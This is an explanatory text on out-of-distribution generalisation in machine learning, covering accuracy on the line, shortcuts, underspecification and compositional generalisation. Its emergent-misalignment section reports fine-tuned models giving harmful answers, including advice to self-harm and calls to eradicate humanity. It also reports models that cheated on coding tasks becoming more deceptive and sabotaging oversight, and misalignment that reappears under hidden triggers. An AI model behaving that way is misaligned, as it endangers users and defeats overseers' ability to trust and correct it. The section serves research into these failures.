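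with the same $a$ and $b$ for every model $f$. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the right-hand side is $0.9 \times 1.282 - 0.5 = 0.654$, and $\Phi(0.654)$ is 74.3%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is 83.7%. Five extra points on familiar data thus go with about nine on the changed data.

Miller and colleagues measured how well the line fits using $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for.

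| Training data | OOD test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| WILDS wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| WILDS wildlife cameras | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
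| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution altered its accuracy on both familiar and changed data, but the same linear relationship held between the two.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each network a skill $s$, and suppose the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. This is the probability that $\tau$ plus some standard normal noise stays below $s$. If difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of difficulty and noise is also normal, with variance $\sigma^2 + 1$, so the network's accuracy is

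$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill in every test set. Label the old and new test sets 1 and 2. Eliminating $s$ gives a line between the two accuracies, with

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

A harder test set makes $b$ negative. The most important assumption is that a single number can describe a network's skill. If some networks were better at daytime images and others at night images, two networks could have the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies, and would not fall on the same line. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this single-skill account is the true explanation.

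Miller and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers that separate two clouds of points in many dimensions. The line relating accuracy on the original points to accuracy on the moved points appears if the clouds move in a random direction chosen independently of the classifiers. An adversary who knew the classifiers could break this relationship by choosing a direction that harms them.

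### Effective robustness

Researchers can use the line to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and a second that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with five for the first.

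The size of the drop alone is a poor measure, however, because drops usually shrink as accuracy rises. On the example line, a model with 90% ID accuracy loses 15.7 points and one with 95% loses 11.3, although neither is unusually robust. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline. They fit a line to standard models, and call the OOD accuracy it predicts from an ID accuracy $x$ the baseline $\beta(x)$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

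$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

With the same line as before, the baseline for a model at 90% ID accuracy is 74.3%. If the model actually reaches 80% on the changed data, it has 5.7 points of effective robustness. In the example of the two models, the baselines would be 60.2% and 74.3%, so the first would have 14.8 points and the second 1.7. (Taori and colleagues use the logit scale, which is very similar to the probit.)

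A change to training can raise effective robustness by lowering ID accuracy, so high effective robustness alone does not make a method useful. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy with the change minus the OOD accuracy without it. For example, adversarial training trains networks on images altered to fool them. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 versions. On average, they were more accurate on the changed images than their ID accuracy predicted, but less accurate than ordinary networks.

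Positive effective robustness was rare at high accuracy. The main exceptions on re-collected and similar datasets were some networks trained on far more images, and they gained only about one to two points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, but that CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, lies well above the line for ImageNet-trained networks.

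Effective robustness depends on which models define the baseline, and it is harder to interpret for a model that was not trained on the in-distribution data. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 classes without any training on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test and its re-collected version followed a different line from those of models trained on CIFAR-10, with a smaller difference between the two tests. This is partly because the networks could not have adapted to the peculiarities of the original CIFAR-10 data, so they can be above the usual line without any special ability to cope with change.

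### When ID accuracy is a poor guide

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data is much weaker for some shifts, and it disappears for tumour detection. In the WILDS tumour task, networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues report that this variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. The fit was also poor for random pixel noise, but $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93 when they changed the noise so that its pattern of variation matched that of the CIFAR-10 images.

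The relationship can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found datasets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse on OOD data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause a reversal, even without an adversary. A model that fits the wrong labels more closely can score higher on ID data but rely more on irrelevant features, so it makes errors when those features change.

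These exceptions make it difficult to choose a model fairly. Suppose a team has trained several networks on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS and wants to report accuracy on sketches. It could choose the network that does best on held-out images in the three training styles, which keeps the sketches unseen. But Teney and colleagues point out that this method will miss the networks with the highest OOD accuracy where ID and OOD accuracy are inversely related.

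The team could instead choose the network that does best on the sketches, but this makes the reported score too high. Suppose 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 70% on sketches, and the team tests them on 1,000 sketches. If their errors were independent, the best score would average nearly 73% by chance. Real networks share many errors, so this effect would be smaller. But a second bias remains even with unlimited test images, because the chosen network may suit sketches in particular and do no better than the others on a fifth style.

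The size of this second bias depends on how much the candidates differ. Repeated use of ImageNet's test set did little visible harm, since networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. In the tumour task, choosing among networks with the same ID accuracy by their results at the new hospital could raise the reported score from a typical value to 95%. It would be fairer to train on photographs and paintings, choose the network on cartoons and use the sketches only for the final score. This leaves only two of the three styles for training, and a network that does well on cartoons may still fail on sketches.

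### Failures hidden by the average

Even a tight line describes only average accuracy over the whole OOD test set. Suppose 80% of the test pictures from a new wildlife camera are taken by day and 20% by infrared at night. A model with 70% ID accuracy gets 60% of the day pictures and 50% of the night pictures right, for a total of 58%. A second model with 90% ID accuracy gets 85% and 30% right, for a total of 74%. The model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy overall, but it is 20 points less accurate on the night pictures.

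Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. They then gave each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to minimise

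$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected OOD examples, both on the probit scale. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size $S$. They repeated the search for different values of $S$ and looked for the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

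| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with inverse correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects from four image collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
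| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full out-of-distribution (OOD) set but −0.60 for the selected 55,000 images. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (pleural conditions) or an enlarged central part of the chest.

A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The negative correlation also held, though more weakly, when the two groups contained different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples were not just the hardest ones.

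These checks are good evidence that the reversals are real, but they do not prove that shortcuts cause all of them. Systematic labelling errors could produce the same pattern. If a picture of a bobcat is labelled "coyote", for example, better models will more often answer "bobcat" and be marked wrong. The researchers also could not always describe what the selected images had in common, and descriptions generated by language and vision models were inconsistent.

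The original finding still holds for average accuracy on particular shifts. If many earlier models fall close to a line when their accuracy on a given shift is plotted against their ID accuracy, a new model of the same kind with higher ID accuracy will probably do better on that shift overall. OODSelect shows that accuracy may not improve for every group of patients or every type of image. A different shift may also have a different line, or none.

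Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular OOD datasets lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. If cows usually stand on grass in both the training and test pictures, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows will do well on both. Accuracy on the line then shows only that the shortcut still works. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and find that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break earlier correlations.

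Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss one reply, which is that a correlation that holds across varied real data is not a harmful shortcut. If a model will only see cows on grass, relying on grass does not reduce its accuracy. But a benchmark in which the correlation holds cannot show that the model would recognise a cow on a beach. The dispute is also a reason not to treat ERM's good results on these benchmarks as proof that shortcuts are rare.

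### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Hospitals and companies often have plenty of new data but nobody to label it. They can estimate a network's accuracy on this data from its confidence. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts with labelled ID data. If the network is right on 90% of these examples, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 74% of the new examples exceed the same level, it estimates OOD accuracy at 74%. The estimate is too high if the network makes more mistakes on the new data but stays just as confident.

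Agreement on the line, from Baek and colleagues (2022), uses agreement between models instead of confidence. The user counts how often each pair of models gives the same answer on ID data and on the new data. This requires no labels. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy on the line holds, these agreement rates usually fall on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. The user can therefore estimate $a$ and $b$ from agreement and apply them to each model's ID accuracy. If agreement gave $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% ID accuracy would again have an estimated OOD accuracy of 74.3%. The estimate could be too high if all the models share a shortcut, because they could then agree on the same wrong answers.

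One explanation of why agreement predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) performance requires the models' confidence to match their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD performance, casts doubt on this explanation. Confidence matched accuracy much less closely on a set of cell images than on artistic versions of ImageNet classes, yet agreement ranked the models better on the cell images, with a correlation of 0.979 against 0.926.

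A newer method needs no data from the new distribution at all. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a network's outputs on pairs of familiar images. For chest X-rays, one set of pairs consists of successive scans of the same patient, and the other of scans of different patients. The score is

$$\mathrm{STAMP}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared output difference, same patient}}{\text{mean squared output difference, different patients}}$$

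The score is high when a network's outputs vary much more between patients than between scans of one patient, which suggests that the network ignores irrelevant details such as how the patient was positioned. The score can be used to rank models but not to estimate their accuracy.

For 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation between STAMP and performance was between 0.844 and 0.855 on three outside datasets, but only 0.311 on a fourth, which covered a single disease. STAMP's average correlation across the four was 0.715, slightly below the 0.727 for the models' performance on labelled in-distribution scans. People who train such models normally have those labels, so STAMP on its own offers little advantage here. It did help to identify models that performed better or worse than expected from their in-distribution performance, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51 on the first three datasets.

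The results for everyday photographs were stronger. Among 27 ImageNet models, STAMP had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The correlation fell to 0.949 after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it fell from 0.905 to 0.662 with the same control. These results come from one recent preprint, and Mahbub and Biswas note that the method becomes less reliable under concept shift.

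## Why does performance fall when the data change?

Accuracy on the line describes how much accuracy networks tend to lose on changed data but does not explain the loss. Learning theory partly explains it by identifying what must hold for a classifier to keep its accuracy. Experiments show how training can produce a network that fails on changed data even when a better one was available.

### A bound on error after a shift

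The total variation distance allows almost any change in accuracy because it counts every difference between two distributions, including differences that would not affect any classifier under consideration. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that depends on the family of classifiers. Take a task with two possible labels, a family $H$ of classifiers, a training distribution $P$ and a test distribution $Q$. Every classifier $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

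$$R_Q(h) \leq R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q) + \lambda$$

The term $R_P(h)$ is the classifier's expected error on the training distribution. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[R_P(h') + R_Q(h')\big]$$

The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors that a single classifier can achieve on the original and new data, so it is small only if one classifier works well on both. If the new data were the same photographs with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped, every classifier's two errors would add up to 1, so $\lambda$ would be 1.

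The middle term, half the $H\Delta H$-divergence, depends on how often two classifiers in $H$ give different answers. Each pair has one rate of disagreement on $P$ and another on $Q$, and the term is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of scans from familiar hospitals and 45% of scans from a new one, and no other pair changes more, the term is 0.40. The training data provide little basis for choosing between these two classifiers, yet one of them must be wrong on each scan where they disagree.

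The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. On test data, $h$ can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong. By definition, the rate of disagreement rises by at most half the divergence between $P$ and $Q$. On training data, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. In symbols,

$$R_Q(h) \leq R_Q(h^*) + \Pr_Q[h \neq h^*]$$

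$$\Pr_Q[h \neq h^*] \leq \Pr_P[h \neq h^*] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(P, Q)$$

$$\Pr_P[h \neq h^*] \leq R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$$

Combining the three lines gives the bound, since $R_P(h^*) + R_Q(h^*) = \lambda$.

Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels, because disagreement does not depend on the right answer. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test distribution, which are usually unavailable. The bound also gives no useful number for a large network. A family of networks that can fit random labels can separate any two samples of ordinary size, so the estimated divergence reaches its maximum and the bound exceeds 1. In deep learning, the bound is useful for identifying the conditions for success.

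### Why no method works under every shift

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a learning method cannot in general do without one of these conditions, even if it studies unlabelled inputs from the test distribution before choosing a classifier. In one example, the training inputs are the odd-numbered points on a fine grid, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Each classifier in the family uses a single cut-off, so it can hardly distinguish the two sets of points, and the divergence is tiny.

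The test points could all have the label 0, or they could all have the label 1. The labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs are the same in both cases, so a learning method cannot tell which is true. Each prediction a classifier makes on the test points is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than guessing.

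This example counts as covariate shift because the two sets share no points, so no point's label changes. Knowing that a shift is a covariate shift therefore guarantees nothing by itself. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a similar proof for the case where $\lambda$ is small but the divergence is large.

They also show that the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training inputs that are more common in the test data, can increase errors. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have the label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The classifier must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of inputs above 0.9. If every test input lies above 0.9 and the label there is still 1, this classifier gets all of them wrong, whereas weighting moves the cut-off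 to 1 and gets all of them right. But if the labels above 0.9 have changed to 0, ordinary training gets every test input right and weighting gets every one wrong. The test inputs are the same in both cases, so choosing a method without test labels means making an assumption about how the data will change.

### Shortcuts

In many practical cases, a classifier that would work on both distributions exists, but training finds a different one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small fully connected network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the answer. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout,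 but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, showing that it had relied on position.

Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, although most people would say that shape was the intended feature. A test set with the same layout would not reveal the problem. The result also depends on the architecture. A convolutional network cannot take this particular shortcut because it applies the same operations everywhere in an image.

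Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well. Similar failures occur outside image recognition. BERT, an early language model, beat chance on a test of arguments partly by checking for the word "not". Agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level, learned to head for the end whether or not the coin was there.

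Ordinary training favours shortcuts because any feature that separates the labels lowers the training error, whatever the reason for the connection. The preference for simple solutions, which helps to explain why networks do well on familiar data, can make this worse. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example, simplified here. The right answer is a million times one input, its cause. A second input is an effect of the answer and is a million times larger than it. Predicting from the cause requires a weight of 1,000,000, while predicting from the effect requires only 0.000001. Gradient descent from zero favours small weights, so the trained model relies almost entirely on the effect. Its predictions fit the training data perfectly but will fail if the effect's relation to the answer later changes.

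### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset, Colored MNIST, in which it is easy to calculate how much a shortcut reduces accuracy. They used it to test invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. They started from handwritten digits and labelled 0–4 as 0 and 5–9 as 1. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time.

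Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the final label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test environment. If the two training environments are the same size, colour is right for 85% of the pooled training data. Whether the shape is right and whether the colour is right are independent events, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images of each kind:

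| Which feature predicts the label correctly | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only colour | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

A classifier only has to choose between shape and colour when they point to different labels. In training, colour is right in about 65% of these cases, so the most accurate classifier for the training distribution always follows colour, and shape can only affect how confident it is. This classifier scores 85% on new data from the training environments and 10% on the test environment, while one that always follows shape scores 75% on both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a version with one bit for the digit and one for the colour, and likewise finds that a model trained in the ordinary way is wrong 90% of the time after the colour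 correlation flips.

The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM came close to this prediction, with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. ERM could therefore learn the shapes, but training favoured colour when it was available. The 87.4% training accuracy is slightly higher than any general rule could achieve, probably because the networks also memorised some individual images.

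The terms of the Ben-David bound show why the colour classifier failed. The classifier with the lowest combined error follows shape and is wrong on 25% of images in both training and testing, so its combined error, $\lambda$, is 0.5. Colour and shape point to different labels for 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, and the difference, 0.375, is half the divergence. Adding both terms to the colour classifier's training error of 0.15 gives a bound of $0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025$. Because this exceeds 1, the bound does not rule out complete failure. The classifier's actual test error is 0.9.

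This dataset involves concept shift, because the correct label for a red 7 usually differs between training and testing. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a version with covariate shift instead. Shape always determines the label, and colour is correlated with the label only because of how the researchers selected the images. Classifying by shape gives perfect accuracy in every environment, so a network cannot improve on that training accuracy by using colour. A network that still relied on colour would do so because colour was easier to learn or because its training set was too small.

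### When the training data leave the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways. A shortcut that is the most accurate rule for the training distribution does not explain these differences, because it should make all the networks fail in the same way. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that are equally accurate on in-distribution data. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers used to set the initial weights, then determine which of these networks it produces.

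Researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet using the same procedure but different random seeds. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images, ObjectNet and the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
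| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 networks' accuracies were spread about 24 times as widely on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which networks would be most accurate on corrupted ones. This does not contradict accuracy on the line, because the networks' accuracies on ordinary images were too similar to reveal a trend. The networks differed little under some shifts. On ObjectNet, for example, the fall in accuracy common to all of them was far larger than the differences between them.

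Networks with similar accuracy can still differ in which images they get right. For the classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, pairs of networks gave different answers on an average of 24.5% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. The divergence term of the bound measures this kind of change in disagreement.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration for each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration for the new one, which could not have been predicted from the standard test.

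### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can leave even more of a language model's behaviour undecided, because people may ask the model about anything. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security vulnerabilities. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers contained instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly, or calls for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated ones.

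Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and added controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they made one training set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested the copies with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. All the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Since the correct and incorrect sets covered the same areas, the content of the answers, not fine-tuning itself, must have caused the difference.

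The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. It was weaker or absent in more realistic settings. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Most studies use another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and typically count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six smaller models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, with ordinary chat data making up half of each training set. One model gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points), and the other five almost never did.

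### Why would a model learn the broader behaviour?

The insecure code fits both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "be harmful". Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining has already given the model an internal representation of malicious characters, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Increasing this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

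Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Increasing individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. This is good evidence that the features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence about why fine-tuning strengthens them instead of teaching the model a narrower rule.

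In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow training data equally well but left the model better aligned on other questions. They found no strong runs of this kind. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning also helped to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Both results suggest that the original model strongly influences which behaviour it learns, although trying a few schedules cannot rule out a narrower solution.

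Another explanation is that the model responds to what the examples imply about how it should behave. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a related effect without fine-tuning, by placing harmful answers in the model's input. The same answers led to different rates of misalignment on other questions, depending on whether the input presented them as demonstrations or as part of a document. After demonstrations of bad financial advice, human raters judged 31.3% of a sample of the model's answers to be misaligned. This shows that context matters when the weights are fixed, but it may not work the same way in fine-tuning.

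Other researchers question how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones, compared with the 4.01% others had reported for harmful code. Almost a quarter of answers in the aesthetic experiment failed the coherence test, so rates this low may partly reflect general damage to the model.

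A newer benchmark, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these problems. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and excluding any from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect does not come merely from the prompts or from fine-tuning in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they showed. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so there is not yet enough evidence to choose between them.

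It is also uncertain how reliably further training removes the misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it, on their test questions, in a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied such remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on them afterwards. It found that common interventions can hide the misalignment, which reappears when a prompt contains certain contextual triggers.

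## Can networks recombine what they know, or extend it to longer problems?

A test can lie outside the training distribution even when every part of it appeared in training. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. For example, someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Length generalisation is the ability to handle problems longer than any in training, such as adding ten-digit numbers after training on three-digit ones.

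To test whether a network can recombine what it knows or extend it to longer problems, researchers have to deliberately keep certain combinations or lengths out of training. If they split their examples at random instead, the test set will contain the same lengths and mostly the same combinations of parts as the training set.

In 1988, before deep learning, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that applies rules to symbols has this property by default, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to have it.

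### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned this argument into a test called SCAN. Its 20,910 commands each translate into one sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method in machine translation. They tried 180 network configurations and several ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets.

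| What the test held out | Training commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | The other 80% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | All commands needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and everything without it | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | "Jump" alone, and everything without it | 1.2% |

The networks could handle "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left", so they had been trained on it as part of longer sequences. JUMP occurred in training only with the single word "jump", and the networks' internal representation of that word was not much like those of "run" and "walk". Even with "turn left", one network could carry out the longer command "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

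The networks failed on long sequences partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

Training on more commands that combined "jump" with other words helped gradually. Accuracy on the remaining such commands was 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would need no such examples, but they did not test people in this study.

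They also conceded that a network might have too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided this problem by testing new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combination, and confirmed the original conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

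### Training a network to recombine

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported that an ordinary transformer could learn to recombine what it knew if it was trained by practising this. Each of 100,000 training episodes used a different made-up language, in which four words stood for coloured circles and three for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The network received 14 phrases with their translations, followed by a new phrase to translate. Since the meanings changed with every episode, it had to work them out from the examples. During testing it did so with its weights fixed, which is called in-context learning.

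Twenty-five people did the same task in a language that the network had not been trained on. People translated correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the correct translation was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately replaced some correct answers during training with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The best version of the network made no errors when it always gave its most likely answer, which is better evidence of its ability.

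The method also solved the "jump" test in SCAN. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong, while one trained on versions of the task with the word meanings swapped got 0.22% wrong. But the method failed on every command when the test required longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrase to translate is unlike that episode's examples. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) has since extended the method from invented words to abstract spatial reasoning.

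Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the network's abilities were narrower than the headline result suggested. In 179 of the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, the combination of operations had already appeared in training under different word labels. On the worst episode, the network was right 41% of the time, and it regularly confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

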